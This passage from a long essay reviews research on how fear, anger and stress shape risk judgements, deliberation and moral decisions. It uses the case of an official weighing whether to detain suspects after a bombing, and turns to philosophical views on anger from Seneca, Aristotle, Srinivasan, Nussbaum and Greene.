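Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, compared the two kinds of emotion directly. Their preregistered meta-analysis combined eight experiments on fear and anger, with 5,336 participants. They induced the emotion in the same way and varied whether the question concerned the threat that had provoked it or a different one, because comparing people upset by a film with people in real danger would have confused the source of the emotion with its strength. They measured how risky the threat seemed to people and what people intended to do about it.

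Anger about something unrelated (incidental anger) lowered people's estimates of risk, as the appraisal-tendency framework predicts, but anger about the matter being judged (integral anger) raised them. Where incidental and integral emotions had effects in the same direction, the integral effect was larger. The framework predicts that fear of any kind raises estimates of danger. If it does, the experiments on unrelated fear that Wake and colleagues pooled probably understate how much fear of a second bomb raises the official's estimate.

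The usual laboratory method may get even the direction of anger's effect wrong. The earlier calculation assumed that anger lowered the official's estimate of the chance of a second attack. If she is angry about the bombing, her estimate may rise, perhaps enough for detaining all twelve people to pass her test. The national experiment after the attacks of 11 September 2001 seems to conflict with this, because its participants were angry about the attacks and anger still lowered their estimates. Both results could hold if angry people expect more danger than calm people but less than frightened ones.

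The larger integral effect that Ferrer and Ellis found may come partly from people's thoughts, not only their feelings. They kept the strength of the emotion constant, but asking about a matching threat also makes the thoughts that came with the emotion more relevant, which is hard to avoid. Someone who has just gone over what angers her about terrorism has been thinking about bombs, and this may make a bomb seem more likely whatever she feels.

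Anger may not be the only emotion whose effect reverses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Emotions and Health Decisions*, report that incidental and integral sadness have opposing effects. The way an incidental emotion is induced may matter too. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, compared a standard fear induction with a more natural one based on a real event, and then measured decisions involving risk. Only men were susceptible to carry-over, which resembles the sex difference that Ferrer and colleagues found for anger. Participants' reports of their emotions also cast doubt on some of the links that earlier researchers claimed between particular emotions and risk taking.

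The official has both kinds of emotion at once. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (2016), a review of the two literatures, notes that researchers had seldom studied the two kinds together, so little was known about their combined effect. Her anger at the landlord might add to her anger at the bomber, or the bombing might make her forget the landlord.

### Helping other people

Emotion may also change how willing people are to help, which matters in a crisis as much as their willingness to punish. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025) is a multilevel meta-analysis, which allows for similarity between results from the same study. Its starting point is that theories predict that unrelated emotions influence behaviour that benefits others, but individual studies have found inconsistent effects.

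Some inconsistency is to be expected, because different unpleasant emotions may affect helping differently. *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior* pooled 41 studies with 10,173 participants and found that sadder people were slightly more helpful (r = .13). In Gummerum and colleagues' games, by contrast, anger made people less generous to a victim. An average across all unpleasant emotions would hide such differences.

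Participants in laboratory experiments also usually experience emotions alone, whereas a disaster affects many people together. Across four studies that included real collective events, *Shared experiences and prosocial responding* found that people responded more generously after going through an emotional experience with others than after going through one alone, whether the experience was pleasant or unpleasant. Experiments on solitary participants may therefore underestimate how much people help each other in an emergency.

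### Which way laboratory results err

Publication bias makes effects look larger than they are. Correcting for it removed the average effect of disgust, and one such correction also removed the average effect of reminders of death. Researchers who preregister their studies now report more failures. *Moral judgement and decision-making*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies in moral psychology, describes several preregistered experiments that found no evidence for the hypothesis. Many of the experiments on anger and fear had small samples and were not preregistered, so their published effects are probably too large as well.

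Laboratory studies may understate the effects of emotion in an emergency, mainly because they ask about judgements unrelated to what caused the emotion. Weak inductions could also contribute, since a film about a bully is much less upsetting than a bombing, but the strength of the emotion seems to matter less. The bitter tonic was strongly disgusting and still made little or no difference to moral judgement, and in Wake and colleagues' data, larger differences in fear did not go with larger differences in caution. Ferrer and Ellis found larger effects for integral emotion, which is caused by the decision itself, without making the emotion any stronger.

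These errors can't simply cancel out. If unrelated disgust has no effect on condemnation, stronger disgust may not have one either. The result for anger and risk may have the wrong sign, and adjusting its size would not correct that. The official's quarrel with her landlord probably affects her decision less than the published experiments suggest, while her fear of a second bomb probably affects it more.

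## What stress, haste and strong feeling do to deliberation

Fear of a second bomb may change how the official thinks, as well as how likely she believes an attack to be. To deliberate about the twelve people, she has to keep many facts and principles in mind, resist the first answer she thinks of, change her view when the evidence changes, and find out what she doesn't know. Psychologists have tested these abilities under stress, anxiety and anger, often with tasks that have agreed correct answers. But most tasks have no moral content, so applying the results to moral decisions takes some guesswork.

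### Holding several things in mind

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using and updating it. In a common test, the n-back task, participants hear a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter, say, three places earlier. The official relies on the same ability when she compares the evidence against two people while remembering the legal time limit and the chance of another attack.

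*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the mental abilities people use to plan and to control their thoughts and actions. The table gives effects as g, which is nearly the same as d. Negative numbers mean that stressed people did worse than the control group.

| Ability | Studies | Effect of stress (g) | 95% confidence interval |
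|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 34 | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Inhibition | 22 | −0.08* | −0.24 to 0.09 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 6 | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |

*Not reliably different from zero.

An effect of −0.20 is small. The average stressed person had a worse working memory than about 58 per cent of the control group. The harm appeared mainly on demanding tasks, where the effect was −0.30, while the effect on easier tasks was −0.05 and not reliably different from zero. The effect was also larger when stress was more severe and in studies that controlled better for other influences, such as medication and smoking. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas estimate an effect of about −0.52 for the best-controlled studies with demanding tasks. An official who tries to keep twelve cases in her head may therefore have her working memory impaired more than the average effect suggests.

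Some studies have found that stress doesn't impair thinking. Geissler and Domes found that stress raised cortisol, a stress hormone, but had no effect on working memory performance. In older adults, pooled experiments suggest that stress may improve working memory slightly (g = 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.33). This matters because people who make grave decisions in a crisis are often much older than the students in most experiments. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* reports that military cadets did better on one test of attention after the real danger of parachute jumps. However, the test involved fairly basic skills, such as searching for items in sequence, and the cadets may also have improved with practice.

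### How long the effect lasts

The official would benefit from knowing whether she will think more clearly if she waits an hour. The body responds to stress in stages. *Disrupted upregulation of salience network connectivity during acute stress* describes a model in which adrenaline-like chemicals first put the brain on high alert and increase activity in regions that pick out important events. Cortisol rises more slowly. To explain conflicting results, the systematic review *Time-dependent effects of acute stress on working memory performance* (2023) hypothesises that working memory suffers during the first ten minutes after the stress and again from about 25 minutes, when cortisol begins to affect it.

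Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas had expected the harm to fade with time. When people take cortisol as a drug, their working memory gets worse at first but improves after slightly more than an hour. In the stress studies, however, the harm grew as the delay before the test increased, possibly because stress also triggers inflammation, which peaks later than cortisol and can impair working memory. The evidence that the harm grows is tentative, because the pattern was no longer reliable once the analysis accounted for how well each study had controlled for other influences.

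These studies followed people after a short ordeal such as a speech. The official's ordeal lasts as long as there may be a second bomb, so she may not be able to judge her state well from the time since the explosion. *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends* (2026) adds that a brain state that helps people detect threats may become harmful if it outlasts the danger. She may have more information after an hour's delay, but the stress research doesn't show that her working memory will have recovered by then.

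### What gets her attention

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that strong emotion reduces the range of cues that people use. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* quotes his view that this can help or harm. When a task depends on a few central facts, ignoring everything else improves performance, but when it depends on many, a frightened person will miss some that matter.

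The best-known example of emotion narrowing attention is weapon focus. Witnesses to an armed crime often look at the weapon and later remember the criminal's face poorly. Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024), in *Myths of trauma memory*, find considerable support for this narrowing, but argue that it is hard to predict what people will attend to. Some survivors of sexual assault remember the attacker's voice, and others remember the wallpaper. Different emotions also give people different goals, and people tend to notice whatever is relevant to their goals. Close attention doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because people mostly remember their interpretation of what they noticed.

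Some experiments have found the opposite of narrowing. In *Dissociable Effects of Valence and Arousal in Adaptive Executive Control*, people in a highly aroused, unpleasant state were easily distracted by things unrelated to their task. The researchers suggest that arousal draws attention to whatever stands out, whether or not it is relevant. If so, the official may notice a photograph of the van near the station and overlook a work rota that shows its owner was elsewhere. The photograph might be more important than the rota, but she would notice it because it is striking.

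### Resisting the first response

Inhibition is the ability to hold back a response or ignore a distraction. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas found that stress had no reliable overall effect on it, but stressed people were better at stopping an action they were about to take, such as pressing a key (g = 0.30), and worse at ignoring irrelevant information (g = −0.21).

Dang (2017), in a commentary on the meta-analysis, argued that this contrast depends on how the researchers classified the tasks. In one task, participants press a key whenever a number appears, unless it is one particular number. Shields and his co-authors treated this as a test of attention, but Dang considered it a test of stopping an action. When the four studies using this task were moved into that category, the benefit of stress fell to 0.06 and was no longer reliable. Dang also argued that several other tasks, such as repeating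 a list of words in order, did not measure inhibition.

In *Response* (2017), Shields replied that people's scores on the disputed task match their scores on other attention tasks, and that stress made people worse at it, as it did with the others. The second argument is partly circular, because classifying the tasks is supposed to help show what stress does to each ability. Shields agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition is still unsettled.

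Stress might also make people impatient. Researchers measure this with delay discounting, which is how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. In a common formula, the present value of a reward is A / (1 + kD), where A is its size, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Someone with a k of 1 per month values €40 in a month at 40 / (1 + 1), or €20, so she has no preference between waiting for the €40 and taking €20 today. If stress raised her k to 2, the later reward would be worth about €13 to her, and she would take the €20.

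*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 14 results from 11 studies and found no reliable effect of stress on choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. The estimate was −0.18 (confidence interval −0.57 to 0.20), so a moderate effect is still possible. An earlier meta-analysis had linked stress to much greater impatience, but most of its studies did not induce acute stress, and some used questionnaires about stressful lives. Forbes and colleagues left out experiments that used the threat of electric shocks, because those aim to produce anxiety, so we can learn little about fear from their result. Choosing between two sums of money is also very different from choosing whether to detain people now or wait for better evidence.

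People under stress might also think more about themselves. Some experiments have found that stress makes people more generous, others that it makes them less so, and others that it has no effect. Most asked participants to share money. In one that measured effort instead, 91 men decided whether to squeeze a hand grip to earn money for themselves or for another person. When this took fairly little effort, stressed men were more willing to squeeze for themselves than for the other person, while calm men showed no such preference. At higher levels of effort, stress did not affect this preference.

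Time pressure also had no consistent effect on people's answers to moral dilemmas. Stress may affect particular parts of deliberation without making people generally impulsive or selfish.

### Changing one's mind

Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch from one rule or way of thinking to another. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, participants use feedback on each choice to work out a rule for sorting cards, such as matching them by colour. The rule then changes without warning, and people who keep using the old one make what psychologists call perseverative errors. The official would make a similar mistake if she kept treating a man as a suspect after the reason for suspecting him had gone.

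In the meta-analysis, the evidence that stress reduces flexibility comes from only six studies with 280 participants, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to fairly large.

Shields, Moons and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Negative Affect on Cognition*, tested anxiety and anger separately. They asked 153 students to write for six minutes about an unresolved matter that made them anxious, one that made them angry, or the previous day, and then gave them a card sorting test. Anxious students typically made about 11 perseverative errors, compared with about 8 in each of the other groups. The difference between the anxious and neutral groups was equivalent to a g of 0.41. The anxious and angry students reported equal levels of stress, so feeling stressed is unlikely to explain why only the anxious students did worse.

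The evidence that anxiety does more harm than anger is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Shields, Moons and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the difference between the anxious and angry groups would not have been significant in their main analysis, but it would have been after they adjusted for age and earlier performance. The emotions were also unrelated to the task. Anxiety about an exam may distract someone from sorting cards, but anxiety about a bomb could make an official concentrate on the evidence about it.

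### Whether anger makes thinking shallow

Anger may still affect how carefully people think. In *Judgment under Emotional Uncertainty*, an early version of their 2001 article, Tiedens and Linton argued that anger makes people feel certain. People who feel certain have little reason to examine the evidence closely, so they rely on mental shortcuts. On their account, fear makes people feel unsure, which should lead them to look more carefully.

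Tiedens and Linton associated disgust and happiness with certainty. In their first study, people made to feel either emotion were more confident about unrelated predictions than people made to feel fear or hope. In a second study, people feeling anger or contentment relied more on whether the source of a persuasive message was an expert than people feeling emotions associated with less certainty did. On this account, the angry official would be too ready to accept a police assessment because it came from a senior officer.

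Later evidence does not support a general effect of anger on how deeply people think. A meta-analysis of 39 studies, with 113 results, compared angry people with people who were calm, sad, happy or afraid, and found no significant effect in any comparison. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful, because Yeo and Ong's pooled correlations gave no sign that angrier people feel more certain. Anger may make people think less carefully in some situations and more carefully in others, which would leave an average effect close to zero.

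Careful thinking can also be one-sided. Ask and Pina found that angry students saw more intent in the club treasurer's behaviour than calm students did, but their experiment does not show that the angry students read the case carelessly. An angry official might study the file on the van owner for an hour and spend most of that time looking for signs that he was lying, so telling her to think harder would not necessarily help.

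### Whether fear makes people look for information

In affective intelligence theory, developed by the political scientist George Marcus and his colleagues, anxiety has a useful role. People usually rely on habits, such as voting for their usual party. A threat makes them anxious, which interrupts the habit and leads them to pay attention and learn. If this is right, a frightened official is likely to ask more questions than a calm one.

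Anxiety may skew the information people look for towards threats. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of experiments in which people waited for unpredictable electric shocks, concludes that anxiety promotes ways of perceiving, attending and learning that help people avoid harm. For *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information* (2014), the political scientists Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson made some participants anxious about immigration and then let them browse a website designed to look like a news site. The anxious participants were drawn to the threatening stories, which they also remembered and agreed with.

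A biased search can mislead someone even if she reads more. Suppose the file on one man contains ten reports, three suggesting that he helped the bomber and seven suggesting that he didn't. If the official is calm and reads four at random, on average 30 per cent of what she reads will be incriminating. If she is afraid and reads six, including all three incriminating reports, the figure is 50 per cent. She knows more, but her picture of the man will be less accurate unless she allows for how she chose the reports.

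It is also unclear whether anxiety makes people learn more. *The associations between discrete emotions and political learning*, an unfinished manuscript by Graf, Donath and colleagues, pooled 66 publications with more than 100,000 participants. Its measures of learning include attention to politics, searching for information, discussion and knowledge. The table shows correlations between emotions and learning, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

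| Emotion | Cross-sectional studies | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | .03* (−.02 to .07) | .06* (−.04 to .15) |
| Anger | .06 (.01 to .12) | .11 (.03 to .19) |

*Not reliably different from zero.

Anger had a small positive relation to learning and anxiety had no reliable one, although the theory stresses the benefits of anxiety. The intervals overlap substantially, so these results don't show that anger does more for learning than anxiety. In the experiments on anxiety, smaller studies tended to find larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The combined measure doesn't distinguish a fair search from a biased one, and Graf and colleagues suggest that angry people may mainly look for arguments to defend what they already believe.

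### Experts who decide quickly

Some people make good decisions under pressure without much deliberation. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. Most of the commanders had considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised the kind of fire he was facing, thought of a response that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan or moved on to another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

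Considering one option at a time probably puts little strain on working memory, which may help experts cope with stress. But the interviews relied on commanders' memories of their own decisions, and people who remember a success may forget the doubts and alternatives that came before it. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how experts believe they decide than of how often their decisions are right.

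Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out when fast judgements deserve trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Fires meet the first requirement because they follow physical laws, and a commander soon sees whether his plan has worked. Long-range political forecasts generally fail the first requirement. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of a judgement when they have had no chance to learn the cues.

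Some decisions in an emergency meet both requirements. A bomb disposal officer may recognise a type of device, and a nurse may see that a patient is about to collapse. The official's decision mostly does not meet them, because she may face only one bombing in her career, and a man's nervousness in an interview may mean that he is guilty or merely that he is under arrest. A senior detective has interviewed far more suspects, but will have learned little from them if he seldom found out who was telling the truth.

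Her own decision may also hide the feedback she needs. Kahneman and Klein tell of a doctor who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. If the official detains all twelve people and no second bomb goes off, she may conclude that she was right, although there would also have been no second bomb if nobody had planned an attack.

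Experience can make her better at judging who is dangerous without making her better at judging how many innocent people she may detain. If she later learned that one of the twelve was an accomplice and eleven were innocent, she would know how accurate her suspicions had been, but she would still have to decide whether stopping him justified holding the others. No later event could settle that for her, whereas a fire commander can learn from a roof collapse that he should have withdrawn his crew.

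## When a judgement changed by fear or anger is a worse one

No experiment can settle how many innocent people the official may detain. Ask and Pina's angry students rated the punishment Jakob deserved at 3.80 out of 7, and the calm ones rated it at 3.09. If he deserved a 4, the angry students were closer. Experimenters use calm people as a baseline, but that doesn't make calm judgements correct. A magistrate who has heard four hundred theft cases may feel nothing and still be far too harsh.

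The four tests of impairment close part of this gap. Students who rated Jakob more harshly because of the text about an unfair employer were judging him partly on something that had nothing to do with him. Their judgement was impaired even if 4 was the right answer, just as tossing a coin is a bad way to decide guilt although it is sometimes right.

Experimenters have rarely collected the evidence that the other tests need. Testing accuracy requires cases in which a confession or a recording later settled what the accused intended. Testing consistency requires asking people about their principles beforehand, and finding out whether they disown their judgements requires asking them again once they are calm. The experiments on anger and punishment described earlier did none of this.

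A judgement can also pass all four tests and still be wrong because the principle behind it is wrong. Whether a principle is wrong is a question for ethics, and philosophers have disagreed about anger in particular since antiquity.

### Seneca's case against anger

In *On Anger*, written in the first century, the Roman philosopher Seneca argues that nobody can keep anger within limits. Like other Stoics, he wanted people to get rid of it altogether rather than moderate it. He thinks a person can refuse the first prompting of anger but can't control it once she has given in, just as someone can choose whether to jump off a cliff but can't stop halfway down. Her reason can't stand apart from the anger and restrain it, because her mind itself has changed. Seneca considers the objection that some angry people do restrain themselves, and replies that their anger was already fading or that fear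 or greed had briefly overpowered it.

Part of this argument depends on how Seneca defines anger. He holds that if anger accepts limits and obeys reason, it should have some other name, so no example of moderate anger could count against him. He also allows that a wise man will feel a slight stirring at a crime, and he might have classed much of what experimenters call anger as such a stirring.

Seneca's argument fits the experiments badly as a claim about how people behave. The angry adults in Gummerum and colleagues' game punished unfair players more severely but left fair ones alone, and three minutes of Tetris seems to have stopped anger from affecting punishment. Seneca could answer that nobody playing for raffle tickets was angry enough to lose control.

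Seneca's other main claim is that punishment does not need anger. A judge should act like a doctor, who tries a change of diet before he opens a vein. The judge should begin with words, go on to mild penalties, and keep the worst penalties for the worst crimes. Seneca takes from Plato the idea that a wise man punishes to prevent the next offence, since nobody can undo the last one. Anger makes this harder because it is uneven. Of two equally guilty men, the one sentenced while the judge's anger is fresh gets the heavier penalty. Even someone who rejects Seneca's view of the purpose of punishment, and thinks offenders should simply get what they deserve, will object if the sentence depends on the order of the hearings.

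Seneca's best-known example is Gnaeus Piso, a commander who condemned a soldier for returning from leave without his comrade. Piso assumed that the soldier had murdered the man, and refused him time to search. The comrade appeared just as the soldier was about to be beheaded, and the centurion in charge stopped the execution. Piso then ordered all three to be killed: the soldier because he had already been condemned, the comrade for causing the condemnation, and the centurion for disobeying an order.

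Piso first wanted to punish and then found his reasons, and culpable control theory explains the angry students' view of Jakob in the same way. But Seneca also describes Piso as a perverse man who mistook harshness for consistency, so his character may explain the executions just as well as his anger does.

Some of Seneca's own examples of calm judgement are more disturbing than the story of Piso. He writes that reason, when it must, "silently and quietly wipes out whole households", including the wives and children of enemies of the state. He also calls drowning infants born weak an act of reason, not anger. The people who did these things may have been calm. Removing an official's anger improves her decisions only if the principles she then follows are good.

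### When an emotion fits its object

Aristotle thought a person could be at fault for not being angry. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, quotes his requirement that a virtuous person be angry "at the right things and with the right people", as well as in the right way, at the right time and for the right length of time. By this standard, an official who felt nothing about the bombing would be at fault, and so would one who was furious with the wrong man or still raging ten years later.

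Seneca reports another of Aristotle's views, that anger is useful in battle as long as it serves as a soldier and not as the general. This view is about whether anger is useful, while Aristotle's remark about the right things and the right people is about whether it is correct. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that these questions need separate answers. An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly, and it may be fitting without being useful or decent. For example, a joke can be funny even if laughing at it is cruel. They call it a moralistic fallacy to conclude that an emotion isn't fitting because feeling it would be wrong.

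Fear represents something as dangerous, so it fits when there is a real danger and the fear is in proportion to it. A climber on a narrow ledge has good reason to be afraid, but she would be safer without the fear if it makes her hands shake. A small child's terror of a shallow puddle doesn't fit, though it may keep him away from the river. The official's fear of a second bomb may have been fitting even though nobody had planted one, because the evidence she had that morning showed a real chance of another attack. She would not have had good enough evidence to feel as if an attack were certain, so that stronger fear would not have been fitting.

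Anger has to meet stricter conditions. According to Srinivasan, anger is fitting, or "apt", only if there was a real moral wrong, not just something the angry person dislikes. Anger at a friend for missing a party he never promised to attend isn't apt, although someone who reasonably thought he had promised has an excuse. The wrong must also be the angry person's own reason for being angry, which probably requires her to know about it. Finally, her anger must be proportionate, so lifelong fury at a friend who lied about enjoying a meal isn't apt. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, rejects the requirement that a person's own reason match the fact that justifies her anger, at least when she is angry about systemic injustice.

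If Srinivasan is right that apt anger requires knowledge of wrongdoing, the official's anger at the man who lent the van can't yet be apt. On the evidence, there is a 15 per cent chance that he was involved, so she doesn't know that he did anything wrong, even if he later turns out to be guilty. Her fear is apt as long as there is a real chance of harm. In the first hours of a crisis, then, fear of another attack may be apt when anger at any particular suspect is not.

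| The official's emotion | When it fits | Does it bear on detaining the van's owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Anger at her landlord | If he wronged her | No |
| Anger at the bomber | Because planting the bomb was a grave wrong | Not by itself |
| Anger at the van's owner | If he knew what the van was for, and she knows that he knew | Yes |
| Fear of a second bomb | If there is a real chance of one | Yes, if holding him might prevent it |

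Anger can therefore be fitting even when it is incidental, since the landlord may deserve all of it, and it can be unfitting when it is integral. Fitting anger can also mislead. The official is right to be angry with the bomber, but her anger may make her more likely to see guilt in a man who thought he was lending a van to move furniture.

### Whether anger is a wish for payback

Martha Nussbaum, a contemporary philosopher who draws on the Stoics, thinks that ordinary anger is never a fitting response to wrongdoing. Like Aristotle, she takes anger to include a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. Angry people may believe that the wrongdoer's suffering will make up for the harm, which is false, because locking somebody up does not repair a railway station or heal anyone hurt in it. Or they may want to lower the wrongdoer's status below their own. Punishment can do that, but Nussbaum thinks the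 wish is morally suspect.

Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger, in which a person thinks something outrageous has happened and turns at once to preventing it from happening again. An official with this kind of anger might still detain the twelve to stop another attack, but not to punish somebody for the last one.

Srinivasan replies that a person can be angry without wanting revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the betrayal and feel the pain of having committed it. She wants the friend to suffer in that particular way, and would get no satisfaction if the friend broke a leg. Srinivasan had made the same point in *Would Politics Be Better Off Without Anger?*, a review of Nussbaum's work in The Nation, where she doubts that many angry victims of racism think making racists suffer would undo racism.

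The experiments offer some evidence about what angry people commonly want, though they can't settle what anger essentially is. In Gummerum and colleagues' games, angry people paid more than calm ones to punish an unfair player and less to compensate the victim. That looks more like a wish for payback than for putting things right. However, players had no way to demand an explanation or an apology, so anyone who wanted recognition could not have shown it.

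### Apt anger that does harm

In a 1965 debate in Cambridge, the writer James Baldwin spoke angrily about what slavery and its aftermath had done to black Americans. His opponent, the conservative William F. Buckley, did not deny the injustice, but asked what anyone should now do about it and warned that black anger would end in a fight with white Americans. Srinivasan uses the exchange to introduce what she calls the counterproductivity critique, the argument that people should not get angry because anger makes things worse for them.

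She grants, for the sake of argument, that anger makes things worse, but she denies that this shows the anger to be mistaken. Suppose an unfaithful lover tells his partner not to be angry because her anger will only make him cheat more. He may be right about the effect, but that doesn't count against her reason for being angry, and his saying it probably gives her another reason.

Srinivasan also thinks that apt anger is valuable in itself, as a way of appreciating an injustice. She compares it with appreciating something beautiful, which is different from knowing that it is beautiful. She thinks that a person who held all the correct moral beliefs and did everything she should, but was unmoved by injustice, would lack something. A sceptic could answer that nothing is missing if the person's conduct is faultless. Srinivasan mainly replies that the same scepticism would also rule out the value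 of beauty and knowledge. Readers who don't share her intuition about the unmoved person have little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

She argues that anyone who tells victims not to be angry has to explain why the bad effects of their anger should outweigh its aptness. Victims who must choose between apt anger and improving their situation suffer a further wrong, which she calls affective injustice. This is not a general defence of acting in anger, and she adds that defending apt anger does not require defending angry violence.

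The victims Srinivasan writes about mostly have little power and suffer much of the harm from their own anger, but if the official's anger affects how she reads the evidence, the people in the cells are harmed. Srinivasan doubts that anyone must always give up apt anger to judge evidence more neutrally. That doubt is reasonable about a victim, but the official owes the twelve a fair reading of their files. In a footnote, Srinivasan accepts that there is a straightforward case against anger that would violate a categorical moral duty to another person.

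Seneca's examples are mostly people with power over others, such as judges, commanders and magistrates. He and Srinivasan disagree about whether anger has any value, but their views on how an angry official should treat a suspect may be fairly close.

### Greene's and Singer's argument against emotional intuitions

Another argument uses the psychology of moral dilemmas to decide which moral judgements to trust. In *The secret joke of Kant's soul* (2008), Greene uses his dual-process theory to argue that philosophers who defend deontological judgements are largely rationalising what they feel. In *Ethics and intuitions* (2005), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer draws on Greene's research to argue that intuitions left over from our evolutionary past may have no authority. For most of human evolution, people could attack one another only at close quarters, which would explain why pushing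 a man off a bridge provokes a stronger reaction than pulling a lever.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out their main argument in steps:

1. The emotional reactions behind deontological judgements respond to whether a harm is "personal", meaning roughly that one person directly injures another.
2. Whether a harm is personal makes no moral difference.
3. These reactions therefore respond to something morally irrelevant.
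4. Deontological judgements therefore carry no weight, while utilitarian ones still do.

Berker doubts the first step because Greene's definition of a personal harm does not match the cases that people reject. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Pushing the turntable would swing them to safety but kill a bystander. This counts as a personal harm under the definition, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene has since accepted that the definition doesn't work.

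The second step may then fail as well. Hardly anyone thinks it matters in itself whether a killer uses his hands or a lever. But if people are reacting to something else, such as whether he creates a new threat or redirects an existing one, that difference may well matter.

Even if both steps hold, the fourth doesn't follow from the third, because utilitarian judgements may also have faults. A deontologist would say that they ignore the separateness of persons: a benefit to five people does not compensate the one who dies for it. Sackris and Dale argue more broadly that features of the situation and of the person deciding influence moral verdicts in ways that show how little insight people have into how they judge, or how they should.

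Berker's main objection is that the brain scans add no support to the argument. The argument is just as convincing without the word "emotional", because it depends on which features matter morally, and brain scans can't show that. Berker also rejects three simpler arguments against trusting emotional reactions. Calling a reaction emotional doesn't show that it is unreliable. Calling it a crude rule of thumb assumes that we already know the right answers, as we do in problems of probability but not in ethics. And if its evolutionary origin discredited it, our capacity to weigh up consequences would be discredited too, since that also evolved.

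The evidence about emotion was weaker than it first seemed. Greene's team had reported that people took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to reject one, which suggested that those who approved had to overcome a feeling first. But the cases included an architect who could push a hated boss off a building, which almost everyone rejected at once. Without cases like that, the difference was no longer reliable.

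Berker's objection has less force against the experiments on unrelated anger. Suppose a film about a bully makes someone harsher towards a parking attendant. Nobody thinks the film is a reason to punish the attendant, so the moral premise is not in dispute. The psychological evidence is also needed, because the students in Goldberg and colleagues' study saw no connection between the film and the cases, and only an experiment could reveal one. Fear of the second bomb is much harder to discredit in this way. The danger is clearly relevant to whether the official should detain anyone, and people who disagree about how much it should count will also disagree about whether her fear has misled her.

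Greene's second argument applies more directly to crises. As Dale and Gawronski summarise it in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, people facing unfamiliar moral problems should trust their utilitarian judgements more than their deontological ones. Greene's reason is that quick reactions are reliable only where evolution, culture or personal experience has trained them. Kahneman and Klein reached a similar conclusion about expert intuition, and a bombing is unfamiliar to most officials.

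But whether a problem is unfamiliar depends on how one describes it. The official has never dealt with a bombing, but rulers have locked people up on suspicion for thousands of years, and the rules against doing so may hold much of what people learned from it. The argument also assumes that deontological judgements are the quick ones, which fits poorly with Gawronski and Ng's finding that more reflection goes with slightly greater sensitivity to norms.

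### Whether people who feel less judge better

If emotion mainly distorts moral judgement, people who have lost some of their capacity for emotion should judge better. In a well-known study published in 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave Greene's dilemmas to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is involved in emotion. As Berker reports, the patients gave more utilitarian answers to the personal dilemmas than the comparison group did.

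The result is hard to interpret, although a utilitarian might see it as an improvement. The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza pointed out that the damage extended into a region associated with reasoning, so the patients had lost more than emotion. Also, Koenigs and colleagues asked participants whether they *would* do the act, and people may be willing to do something they think is wrong.

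The dilemmas were another problem. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify Greene's cases, a majority found a real choice between a deontological and a utilitarian option in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. Being more willing to act in these dilemmas therefore does not necessarily mean being more concerned for the greater good.

Another reason for doubt is that many patients with this kind of damage make personal decisions that are disastrous by almost any standard. Berker thinks it awkward to cite such patients in support of the dual-process theory and then, in effect, advise everyone to be more like them. But as with the bankrupt patients mentioned earlier, their bad decisions are weak evidence about fear or anger in particular.

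Research on psychopathy raises a similar question with far larger samples. People with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsiveness, also give more utilitarian answers to ordinary dilemmas. Gawronski and Ng pooled the studies that had used the CNI model to separate the possible reasons for this.

| Estimate | Correlation with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
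|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to norms (N) | −.45 | −.53 to −.37 |
| Sensitivity to consequences (C) | −.15 | −.23 to −.06 |
| Preference for inaction (I) | −.16 | −.21 to −.11 |

People with more psychopathic traits were much less sensitive to moral norms and, if anything, slightly less sensitive to consequences. They can still look more utilitarian. Suppose sensitivity to consequences (C) falls from 0.20 to 0.15, sensitivity to norms (N) from 0.40 to 0.20, and general preference for inaction (I) from 0.50 to 0.45. Under the model's equation for a trolley-type dilemma, the chance of sacrificing one person to save several then rises from 44 to 52 per cent, even though concern for the number of lives has fallen.

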